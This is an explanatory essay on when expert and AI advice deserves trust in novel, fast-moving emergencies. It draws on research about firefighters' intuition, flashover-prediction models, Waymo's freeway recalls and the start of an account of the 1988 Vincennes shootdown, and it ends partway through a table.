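# When AI advice can be trusted in novel, fast-moving emergencies

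## What makes judgment trustworthy in an emergency

In an emergency, someone has to decide what to do before the facts are known. A fire commander decides whether to pull a crew out of a burning building, a doctor whether to start treatment before the lab results arrive, and an air-defence officer whether to fire at an unidentified aircraft. Many of these people now have a computer adviser, such as a program that forecasts where a fire will spread, an alarm that scores hospital patients for risk, a planning tool for military staffs, or a general chatbot. They need to know when to act on its advice.

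People responding to emergencies lack time most of all. They have seconds in some jobs and a few hours in others, which rules out the usual ways to check doubtful advice, such as a second opinion or a small trial. Mistakes kill people and often cannot be undone. Information arrives late, in pieces, and some of it is wrong. The situation may also be unlike anything the adviser has met, and then a long record of good advice may be little reason to trust the next piece.

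Psychologists studied when to trust human experts' judgment long before anyone asked the same question about AI. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if the environment offers reliable cues and the professional has had an adequate chance to learn them. Both conditions also apply to a trained model, with some adjustment.

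### New to whom

Every emergency is new in some respect, but here "novel" means that a situation differs from those the adviser learned from in a way that changes the right action. A house fire is novel if the floor will give way ten minutes sooner than such floors normally do, but not if only the wallpaper is different.

It also matters who is new to the situation. A driving system trained only in cities without snow has no experience of blizzards, but any driver from Minnesota has been through dozens, so a person on the spot can catch the system's error. A physician may face a disease that she has never seen but that textbooks describe, and a model trained on those textbooks has plenty to draw on. The model's advice is then worth most to her just when she is least able to check it. Some situations are new to everyone. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural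 supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Those crews had had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves, and a developer would have found almost no similar fires to train a model on.

### Two schools and one answer

Klein belongs to the school of naturalistic decision-making, which studies how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure and uncertainty. The school grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot showed in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly identified the promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight. Klein's research on fire commanders in the 1980s produced similar findings, and his school has tended to admire experts and to look for the cues they use.

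Kahneman comes from the study of heuristics and biases, where researchers look for systematic errors in judgment and have a much lower opinion of experts. The field traces back to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 comparisons between forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate almost every time, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read the book a year later, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how the man would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

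The two men expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Much of the old dispute arose because the two sides had chosen to study different jobs.

They share Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings up a memory, which supplies the answer. If that is right, skilled intuition requires cues that actually correlate with what is being judged and a person who has had the opportunity to learn them.

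### Reliable cues

The first condition is environment validity, which is how stable the relation is between observable cues and subsequent events or the outcomes of actions. Kahneman and Klein rate the validity of firefighting and medicine as fairly high. A building about to collapse very probably gives early signs, and so does an infant developing an infection. Experts can recognize such signs without being able to name them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could identify infected infants before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and compiled a list of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

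"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" describes zero-validity environments, where no available cues predict the outcome. Its examples are the future price of a single stock and long-range political forecasts. If public information could predict the stock's price, the price would already reflect it. Philip Tetlock followed expert political forecasters for some fifteen years and found them no better at long-term prediction than untrained newspaper readers. Neither more experience nor a faster computer would have helped them, because there were no cues to learn.

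An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. According to Kahneman and Klein, this is true of poker and warfare, where the better move reliably improves the odds but can still lose. This makes any emergency adviser harder to judge, since a single bad outcome or rescue doesn't prove whether the advice was good.

### Practice and honest feedback

The second condition is learning, which requires long practice and quick, clear feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that the highest levels of skill take thousands of hours of practice, often around ten thousand, and that the practice has to be challenging. Someone who sees only elementary medical cases, for example, stops improving. It also describes a chess experiment relevant to novel situations. Masters who glanced at a position from a real game could reproduce it far better than novices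 could, but this advantage disappeared when the experimenters scattered the pieces at random. The advantage depended on patterns that real games produce, not on better memory in general.

Good feedback is accurate as well as fast and clear, and accuracy is easy to overlook. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked environment" for a setting whose feedback teaches the wrong lesson. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. He spread the disease this way, so many of the patients he examined fell ill. He had practice and frequent, clear feedback, but he wrongly concluded from it that he was good at diagnosis.

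### Skill that stops at an invisible line

These conditions depend on the task more than on the person, and the records of whole professions support this. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed the contradictory findings about expertise to the fields that researchers had chosen. Decision researchers had looked mainly at behavioural fields such as clinical psychology, while cognition researchers had looked at static ones such as physics. His review found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Predictable outcomes, good feedback and stable subject matter favoured the first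 group. The need for stability puts judgment in emergencies at a disadvantage, because conditions change quickly.

Weather forecasting offers a cleaner comparison, because the same people perform several tasks. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. Forecasters do less well with hail. When deciding whether to trust a forecast, it is therefore more useful to know what is being forecast than who made the forecast.

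Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some of a job's tasks and none at others that look similar, and they believe it is the rule. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will sell its products but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Klein was thinking of experts who meet an unfamiliar case of their usual task, and Kahneman of people who apply knowledge that works in one task to another where it doesn't. In both situations, the professional and anyone watching will find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

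### Why confidence is a poor guide

An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to when her intuition can be trusted, because nothing about an intuition shows where it came from. An intuition from ten years of practice and one from a crude mental shortcut both come at once and without visible reasons. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, as a few seconds' arithmetic would show, but about half the students at top American universities get it wrong.

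People's confidence depends much more on how well the pieces of evidence fit together than on how good they are. Three reports that repeat the same rumour will make a commander more confident than two independent reports that partly conflict. The errors are large. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

Good experts do notice when something is off, which matters a great deal in novel emergencies and seems to be an exception to the poor record of confidence. Some physicians sense that a case fits no familiar category and stop to search for the true diagnosis, and Kahneman and Klein regard this ability as one of the signs of real expertise. They explain that an expert who knows a pattern well can see when a situation departs from it, but that people are bad at sensing when their own intuition is faulty. A commander's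 report that a fire is behaving strangely is therefore evidence about the fire, while a report only that he feels certain provides very little.

Detecting anomalies therefore depends on prior expertise, because a novice has no firm expectations for the situation to violate. Someone who recognises that a case is strange still has to work out what to do about it, and may not succeed.

### When formulas beat people

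Kahneman and Klein also discuss algorithms, by which they mostly mean simple statistical formulas. They rely on a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, chiefly in psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate than human judges in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65, and less accurate in 8. Kahneman and Klein find that algorithms have a clear advantage in two situations. When validity is low, a formula can extract a little value from weak cues because it weighs them the same way every time, while a person given the same file twice may reach two conclusions. When validity is very high, as with the automatic trains at airports, algorithms do better because people's attention lapses.

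The two authors add that none of these studies caught clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had found. That observation has aged. It concerned formulas with a handful of variables, whereas current models take in images, long medical records and free text, and could well pick up strong cues that people miss. Their account of what it takes to build a dependable algorithm has held up better. The builders need:

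- confidence that they have listed the right variables
- a reliable and measurable criterion of success
- a body of similar cases
- enough benefit to justify the cost
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

A novel emergency by definition does not meet the third requirement, and it may not meet the first or last. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, and to watch for changes in the environment as well as errors. They concede that this is hard to sustain because operators become passive when a machine is in charge, which is a form of automation bias.

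### The same conditions for a trained model

A trained model's environment consists of the process that produces its cases and the channel through which it receives them. A commander inside a burning house can feel the heat through his coat. A program that has only the address, the wind speed and a floor plan lacks that cue, so the same fire is a less valid environment for the program. Written descriptions can lose information in the same way. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler report, dermatologists diagnosed skin conditions less accurately from a complete and correct list of the visible signs than when they examined a photograph as they normally would. A chatbot that depends on a frightened person's typed summary has a worse list, because the summary may be incomplete or wrong.

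A model's practice consists of its training examples and any simulated ones. The number of relevant examples matters more than the total, but with large models it is often hard to tell which examples are relevant. A model trained on texts about chemistry, ventilation and warehouses may advise well on a battery fire in a warehouse, even if none of its examples described one. It may also give fluent advice that suits a different kind of fire.

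A model's feedback comes from labels that people attach to the data, recorded outcomes, or raters who mark its answers. Each source can mislead. Labels may record what doctors did rather than what the patient needed. Raters may reward an answer because it sounds competent. Outcomes mislead when the advice changes them. If a warning gets a village evacuated before a flood, the record shows no casualties, and a model trained on such records could learn to treat the warning as a false alarm. Many models also don't learn during use, so even when people at the scene find out within the hour that the advice was wrong, the model doesn't change until its developers retrain it.

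Even a model that meets both conditions for ordinary cases may fail in a rare one without leaving much trace in its score. Let p be the share of novel cases in a test, F the accuracy on familiar cases and N the accuracy on novel ones. Overall accuracy is then

(1 − p) × F + p × N.

Suppose one case in a thousand is novel and the model gets 99% of the familiar ones right. It scores 99.0% overall if it gets every novel case right and 98.9% if it gets them all wrong. Few buyers would choose between two products on that difference, but in an emergency service, people may die if the model gets the novel case wrong.

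In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The mix of cases may change, as when an ageing town sends a hospital older patients, or the meaning of a sign may change, as when a symptom that once indicated one illness now indicates another. The second kind is more dangerous because the inputs can look normal. Shift describes a whole stream of cases, while novelty describes a single case, and either can occur without the other. A hospital's patients can grow older on average without any one of them needing unusual treatment, and a stable stream of patients will still occasionally include a novel case.

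An adviser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the forecasts it makes with 80% confidence come true. People who say they are 90% sure but are right only 70% of the time are badly calibrated, and a model can do better than that. But calibration, like accuracy, is an average, so a model that is well calibrated overall can still state misleading confidence in novel cases. It might be right in 900 of the 1,000 cases where it states 90% confidence, yet wrong in all ten of those that are novel.

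Abstention means declining to give a recommendation or passing the case to someone else. It is the natural response to a case that does not fit familiar patterns, but whoever takes over needs time to understand the situation. That delay may be acceptable if there is an hour to decide, but if there are only eight seconds, abstaining can be worse than giving a mediocre answer.

### A good record and a closed freeway

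Waymo's driverless taxis have a strong average safety record but have also failed conspicuously. The software drives the cars itself rather than advising a driver, so their record shows how it performs when no person filters its choices. By June 2026 the cars had covered 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million of those miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The company has an interest in this figure, but an outside study found a similar one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, in which the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes.

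On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard there. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Similar incursions in May had already led to restrictions and corrections. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (2026) describes cars that had passed ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls in November, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

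Waymo attributed the closed-lane events to unusual circumstances and said they had caused no collisions or injuries; it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view, whereas a human driver would assume the officer was still there.

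All of this is consistent with the 82%. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the cars have not yet driven enough freeway miles for a statistical test. It also counts injury crashes, so near misses with road workers don't affect it. Waymo argues that its cars could not have such low crash rates if they were unable to handle difficult situations. This argument is sound for common dangers, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, which the cars encounter all the time because they drive millions of miles a week. It is much weaker for dangers that are too rare to affect the crash rate.

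It is unclear whether the closure was new to the model. It was certainly not new to the road workers, and after May the company had examples to learn from. Fractionated expertise describes the episode better than novelty does, because the software drives very well on city streets but has a weakness in a related task that looks much the same to a passenger. The May corrections did not remove that weakness.

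### Compared with what

An adviser with such gaps can still deserve trust, because the human alternative has them too. Advice deserves trust when following it is expected to do better than the best alternative available in time. That alternative may be the commander's own judgment, a standing procedure, a specialist who will answer the phone within a minute, or waiting.

"Expected" here includes the size of the errors as well as their number. Suppose an adviser is right nine times in ten and each error causes 100 units of harm, for an average of 10 per decision. A cautious routine that causes 5 units of harm every time is the better choice, although it never gives the ideal answer. The test can also favour a weak adviser. A model that is right in half of the truly strange cases is worth consulting if the exhausted officer on duty would be right in a third of them and both kinds of mistake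 do the same harm.

Whether an AI's judgment seems trustworthy can depend on whom it is compared with. Waymo compares its cars with all the drivers on the same roads, including drunk and distracted ones, which is the right baseline for judging whether the cars reduce injuries overall. In other work, the company uses a stricter baseline of a sober driver who is watching the danger. At the closure on Route 101, the relevant comparison was an ordinary motorist who could understand what a row of cones meant. The same software could therefore deserve trust on a San Francisco street but not on the freeway half an hour later.

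Human judgment also weakens in novel situations, for the same reason. The chess masters lost their advantage on the scrambled board, and long experience of ordinary buildings could mislead a crew in the damaged skyscraper. The person usually has the better claim to decide when the situation is new only to the model, and the model may have it when the situation is new only to the people. When it is new to everyone, neither has a relevant track record, so the choice between them has to depend on which cues still indicate what they used to, which mistake would be worse, and whether there is time for a reversible step.

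## Fire commanders: recognising the familiar and noticing the strange

Firefighting gives commanders reliable cues and, often, the quick feedback that skilled intuition requires. For example, when water reaches the place where a fire is burning, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. In 1985 the US Army funded a study of how fire commanders use their experience, as part of its research on computer aids for military staffs.

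### Decisions that did not feel like decisions

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers about 32 incidents that had tested them (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak). The officers had 12 to 37 years of experience, with an average of 23. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every moment when the officer could have done something else. They found 156 of these decision points. At 78% of them the officer decided in under a minute, and at 61% the fire was about to get out of control or lives were in danger.

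The commanders rarely compared options. The researchers had guessed that commanders would save time by comparing only two options instead of many, and had thought even that a radical idea. Most commanders denied having made decisions at all. To confirm that an alternative had existed, the interviewers had to ask what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggest an answer.

At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer matched the situation to a prototype, a general picture of a type of incident built from many similar ones. Officers deliberated between options at 18 points and had to construct a new option at 11. They almost never reasoned from a single earlier fire. In one exception, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

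A prototype includes knowledge of causes as well as a standard response. In one house fire, the commander sent a hose crew in through the front door. Breaking a back window and spraying from there might have been faster, but it would have driven the fire further into the house. He could explain this to interviewers later, but at the time he had simply sent the crew in.

### The recognition-primed decision

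Klein and colleagues used the interviews to build a model of the recognition-primed decision, in which a commander recognises a situation as typical, takes the action that goes with it and checks that action by imagining the result. As a procedure, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The commander takes in cues such as the colour of the smoke and the type of building, along with the goals and the likely causes.
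2. She recognises the situation as typical of some kind. This gives her expectations about what will happen next and a queue of actions, with the most usual one first.
3. If there is time, she imagines carrying out the first action in this particular place.
4. If it works in her imagination, she orders it. If it has a flaw, she changes it, and if she can't fix the flaw, she moves on to the next action.
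5. She watches whether events match her expectations, and reassesses the situation if they don't.

The commander takes the first option that is good enough, so she always has an action ready, which matters when a fire is growing. Klein (1995) adds in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* that the first option an experienced firefighter thinks of is usually workable.

One rescue shows how the imagined check works and how it can fail. A semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was dangling from the supports of a road sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard harness, which straps on from the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over, then fastening the harness from behind, and realised that the first would endanger her and his crew and the second would strain her back. Another standard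 device had the same problem, and he could think of no simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He had gone through four options in less than a minute without comparing any two of them.

The crew put the belt on her, but it was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and she slipped through it into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. Tests the next day confirmed the commander's worry about the harness, and he realised that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had foreseen the problem with familiar equipment but not with a belt he had never used this way. Mental simulation probably depends on experience as much as recognition does, so it is a weaker check on actions that are new to the person imagining them.

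### The hot, quiet house

The clearest case of an officer noticing something strange happened ten years before the interview. A captain led his crew into a house, saw flames shooting up in a back room and had his men spray them. The water made little difference. The room was unusually quiet and unusually hot, which he could feel because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within about a minute. The main fire had been in the basement, directly under them.

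The captain credited his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what he expected and what he observed. In the fires he knew, a room this hot would have been noisy, and water that reached the seat of the fire would have cooled it. This room was quiet and stayed hot. A fire below the floor could heat the room while staying quiet and out of reach of the hose.

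The captain knew only that this fire was not behaving like the others. He did not know where it was or that the floor was weakening, but he did not need to, because leaving was the right response to almost any explanation. The order to leave would have been much harder to give if he had believed a child was upstairs. Noticing that a case is strange helps most when a safe general response, such as withdrawing, is available, and less when every option carries a serious risk.

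The main text of the report describes the crew as outside when the floor fell, but in the longer account in its appendix, the captain was still inside. As the men left, they shouted that a colleague was missing, and the captain stayed behind, although he had earlier sent that man outside for a break. The captain was at a window asking about him when the floor of the next room collapsed, and he jumped out. He had recognised the danger in time but nearly died because of a misunderstanding about who was in the building.

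Klein and colleagues also found this kind of recognition to be rare, with only three decision points at which a failed match made an officer reassess the situation. The sample probably favours successes, since a captain who had ignored the heat and the quiet might not have lived to be interviewed.

Other officers described signs that people missed or doubted. At one house, unusual construction fed and hid the fire, and crews took about an hour to find the source. A trusted firefighter had reported the second floor clear only minutes before flames burned through the roof. Even a correct warning is of little use if the person in charge has no reason to trust whoever gives it. At a plastics factory, a captain radioed from the roof that the fire was getting out of hand and the roof was becoming dangerous. He was not used to working with the commander and felt his warning carried too little weight,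 so he climbed down and repeated it in person.

Klein later reviewed 25 decisions labelled poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, and a smaller number came from a lack of timely information. In the remaining cases, the decision maker had all the information needed but found a reason to dismiss each clue. The captain in the hot, quiet house could have done the same by telling himself that the hose needed a little longer.

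### A fire outside everyone's experience on the scene

At Christmas 1983, a storage tank ruptured at a station that pumped oil and gas to the American Midwest. The oil ignited and sent up flames more than 50 feet high. The wind chill was 40 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, and the site had no hydrants. Crews came from six small towns, and many firefighters wore masks against the cold, so it was hard to see who was in command.

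Some of the problems were still familiar. When oil began creeping along a ditch towards a chemical plant, volunteers blocked the ditch with salt and gravel. The officers also evacuated nearby homes. But they did not know how to put out a fire burning around the rim of a tank that held 96,000 barrels of oil. Years earlier, one captain had climbed a ladder to smother such a fire with foam, but the officers thought this tank might burst and would not send anyone up. They sprayed foam from the road, but the wind broke it up. They had steel pipes made to carry foam over the side of the tank, but the heat destroyed the foam. "Our heads were like stone," the commander recalled. They set aside the third day just to plan.

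The table below, from Klein and colleagues, shows the change by comparing the pumping station with the other 29 incidents. The researchers counted the pumping station as three incidents because it lasted so long.

| | Other incidents | Pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to a prototype | 117 | 10 |
| Deliberated between options | 10 | 8 |
| Constructed a new option | 7 | 4 |
| Total decision points | 134 | 22 |
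| Decided in under a minute | 116 | 6 |

Officers matched the situation to a prototype at only 45% of decision points at the pumping station, compared with 87% elsewhere. The report's text gives the share of deliberated decisions at the pumping station as roughly 59%, which would be 13 of 22, but its table gives 12, and only if constructed options count as deliberation. This difference does not alter the pattern, but the categories were evidently hard to apply.

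It is also unclear how much of the change came from novelty. Most of the deliberation took place in meetings, and groups have to discuss options aloud even when one member would have known at once what to do. Time pressure was also lower, falling in the bottom two of four levels at 19 of the 22 points, compared with 42 of 134 elsewhere. Unlike the captain in the hot, quiet house, the officers at this fire had time to meet, which is partly why they slowed down.

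The local crews eventually needed outside help. The first experts, sent by an oil company, ignored the chain of command and boasted of their courage. Their truck needed fuel and then froze before they could apply enough foam. Two specialists from another firm arrived later, at four in the morning, and the fire chiefs could see that they knew exactly what to do and where to get the equipment. The crews took seven days in all to contain the fire.

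The local crews had therefore never seen a fire like this one, but other people had. Their best decision was to find one of those people, although neither an outsider's reputation for expertise nor a confident manner had helped them judge whom to trust.

### What the interviews leave open

These findings rest on the officers' memories of incidents, more than half of which had happened within the previous year, though four were over five years old. The officers found it hard to estimate how long a decision had taken, and the researchers inferred much of the time pressure. Their time estimates also exclude the time an officer spent working out what was happening, which Klein and colleagues acknowledge was often the most important part. Colleagues reviewed each analysis, but the team did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

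Most importantly for trust, the study did not measure whether the decisions were right. An officer who matches a fire to the wrong prototype also decides quickly and sees no need for alternatives. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warn that years of experience and rank do not always reflect performance. They also argue that expertise often shows only in rare problems, because most trained people can handle routine ones.

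Klein and colleagues presented their interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model. But they chose difficult incidents and asked first about rules and deliberate comparisons, which should have made deliberation easier to find. They still found little of it, which is more convincing than the same result would have been for routine fires.

Head-mounted cameras have since provided a better record. In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) recorded 23 British incident commanders at 33 incidents. They coded the commanders' activity in the footage as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Two researchers separately coded three excerpts and agreed more than 95% of the time. Within a day of recording, the researchers also played the footage back to the commanders and asked what they had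 been thinking.

Under British guidance at the time, commanders were supposed to assess, plan and then act, but they mostly skipped planning. At 27 of the 33 incidents, the first assessment led straight to action. An average incident had about 41 episodes of assessment, 17 of action and fewer than six of planning. The pattern held for both urgent and less urgent incidents, so it is unlikely that commanders skip planning only when rushed.

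This supports the recognition part of Klein's model more clearly than the mental simulation part. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found that commanders rarely showed signs of anticipating how things would develop before they acted. They may have imagined the result too briefly for the camera or their memory to capture it. Or they may often not have imagined it at all, and the rescues in the 1985 interviews may have been memorable partly because the officers had stopped to think. The British study did not measure the quality of decisions, so it can't show whether skipping the simulation did any harm.

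A later experiment, *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* (Butler, Bowers and colleagues, 2021), tested whether commanders can tell when a case is exceptional. British rules let commanders depart from standard procedure under certain conditions, such as to save a life. The 43 commanders in the study, who had served almost 23 years on average, went through two simulated emergencies. In one, five children had fallen into a remote sinkhole, so the rules allowed commanders to depart from procedure. In the other, a contained fire in a high-rise flat threatened nobody and called for the standard response.

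Ten commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole, compared with 23 at the ordinary fire. Only five departed from it at the sinkhole but not at the fire, as the guidance intended. A blood test indicated more stress after the sinkhole, and Butler and colleagues suggest that stress pushes people back towards familiar rules. If so, people may become less flexible in the emergencies that most require flexibility.

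The commanders who waited at the sinkhole may still have been right. The standard procedure was to call in specialist rescuers, and the alternatives included lowering a firefighter with equipment that could not pull anyone back up. The experiment recorded which commanders broke the rules but did not test whether doing so would have saved the children, and it had only one scenario of each kind. It is harder to excuse the commanders at the ordinary fire who sent in one hose crew without the second crew that was supposed to protect its escape route, because nothing in the situation justified the risk.

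### A machine that predicts flashover

Klein and colleagues also predicted that commanders under time pressure would ignore computer programs that propose options, or decide worse with them, but would benefit from programs that give them a better picture of the situation. P-Flash, developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the second type of program. It warns of flashover, when nearly everything flammable in a room ignites almost at once, and the crew decides how to respond.

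The main technical problem is that heat detectors fail before flashover, which typically begins at about 600 degrees Celsius, because ordinary detectors work only up to about 150. P-Flash therefore estimates the missing temperatures from the trend before a detector failed and from working detectors in other rooms, then predicts whether flashover is coming. Tam, Wang and colleagues' *Development of a Flashover Prediction Model for Compartment Fires* describes a version built from 1,000 simulated fires. It was about 83% accurate in judging whether flashover was already happening and 81% accurate in judging whether it was about to happen.

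The researchers trained P-Flash on simulated fires because burning down thousands of real houses was impractical. According to NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger*, they simulated 5,041 fires in a three-bedroom, single-storey house, varying which furniture caught fire and which doors and windows were open. They used 4,033 of the fires to train P-Flash, 504 to tune it and the remaining 504 for the final test, in which it correctly predicted flashover one minute ahead in about 86% of fires. Most of its errors were warnings that came too early, which the developers preferred to missed flashovers.

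The team then tested P-Flash on temperature records from 13 real fires that a safety organisation had set in a house of the same design. It did well at predicting flashover up to 30 seconds ahead when the fire started in an open area such as the kitchen or living room, but it almost never predicted flashover when the fire started in a bedroom with the door closed.

According to NIST, the likely explanation is that heat builds up faster in a small closed room. The simulations drew on laboratory fires, many of which had burned in large open spaces, and temperatures in the real house rose nearly twice as fast as in the simulated data. The floor plan was the same, and the training had included closed bedroom doors. But the relation between the early readings and what came next was different, so testing on more simulated fires could not have revealed the problem.

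The type of error also changed. In the simulations P-Flash tended to warn too early, but in the closed bedrooms it failed to warn. A crew that knew only the simulation results might have taken the lack of a warning as fairly good evidence of safety, when in a closed bedroom it was almost no evidence at all. With just 13 burns, the real failure rate is uncertain, but the 86% figure clearly did not apply to closed bedrooms.

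Like P-Flash, the captain faced a hidden fire that did not fit the patterns he had learned, but he acted on the misfit. P-Flash, which had a narrower job, received temperature readings that rose much more steeply than those in its training data, at least until the detectors failed, yet it still produced an ordinary prediction. A developer could add a separate check for readings outside the training range, but would have to test that check on real fires too. NIST has also used a method called DeepLIFT to show which places and moments a flashover model relies on. This could expose a model that relies on the wrong detector, but it does not by itself reveal that a fire is new to the model.

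P-Flash had also been trained on only one house. Its successor, FlashNet, represents a building as a network of connected rooms to handle different layouts. NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters* reports that the researchers simulated more than 41,000 fires in 17 kinds of homes. They trained the model on nearly 25,000 of them and used the other 16,000 for tuning and testing. Its best accuracy was 92.1%, with 30 seconds' warning, and it missed fewer flashovers than the five other programs it was compared with.

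The researchers also tested FlashNet without any prior information about the building or the fire, which crews often lack, and called the results promising. But the 92.1% is a combined score for all 17 kinds of homes, so it doesn't show how well the model handles floor plans left out of training. It also comes entirely from simulated fires. When NIST published the results in 2022, the researchers still planned to build and burn their own structures, a step they considered essential before anyone used the model in a real emergency.

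A more recent model, gFlashNet, needs less data for each new building. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cost-Effective Data-driven Approach to Flashover Prediction across Diverse Residential Layouts*, train it on some layouts and then adjust it to each new one with a smaller set of simulated fires. That would suit a building whose owner can have this done in advance. It is less help to a crew arriving at an unfamiliar address, because they have no time to run the simulations.

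### Where fire services use AI

*Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, a study of how responders make decisions early in an emergency, finds that digital decision aids have had limited adoption and effectiveness at the tactical level, among commanders at the scene. One reason may be that designers have not fitted the aids to the way responders work. The study also notes that new hazards such as lithium-ion batteries are exposing the limits of existing procedures. Crews may therefore most want advice on the fires for which developers have the fewest examples.

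American wildfire agencies use AI more widely, but mainly to find and monitor fires. Falconer reports in *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (2026) that they use it with cameras, satellites and weather prediction to detect fires and send crews sooner. It also helps analysts separate real fires from noise in satellite data. An analyst can often check a suspected fire against another image, so a false alarm does much less harm than a mistaken order to send a crew into a building.

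Researchers are now working on systems that recommend actions. A team that includes Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington predicts how several wildfires would develop over two weeks under different levels of firefighting, then calculates where to send the crews. Klein and colleagues doubted this kind of aid for decisions made in seconds, but officials who allocate crews over days have time to question a recommendation and change it.

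Jason Fallon, who heads wildfire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer that it was not yet clear how much such research would help. He expects people to keep control of strategy, partly because a model has only the information people can give it. That information might not include, for example, the fact that the residents at the end of a road have no cars and will need help to evacuate.

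## Two air-defence errors: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air-defence crews can have even less time than fire commanders, and they usually cannot see their target. They rely on a machine to show them what is in the air, and in some systems the machine also classifies it. In July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that their computer had tracked correctly. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft after their computers had reported incoming missiles.

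### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47 GMT on July 3, 1988, with about 290 people on board. Missiles from the Vincennes hit it seven minutes later, and nobody survived. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs those minutes from the crew's testimony and from the tapes of Aegis, the ship's radar and combat computer system.

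The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before the airliner took off. Bandar Abbas served both military and civilian aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. The crew had the airline timetable, but the flight left 27 minutes late. Three minutes into the flight, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned sharply to keep the other on target, throwing books and equipment off the consoles.

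The table compares what Aegis recorded with what the crew reported or did. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Aegis recording | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending a code in a mode that airliners use | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Report a code associated with Iranian F-14s |
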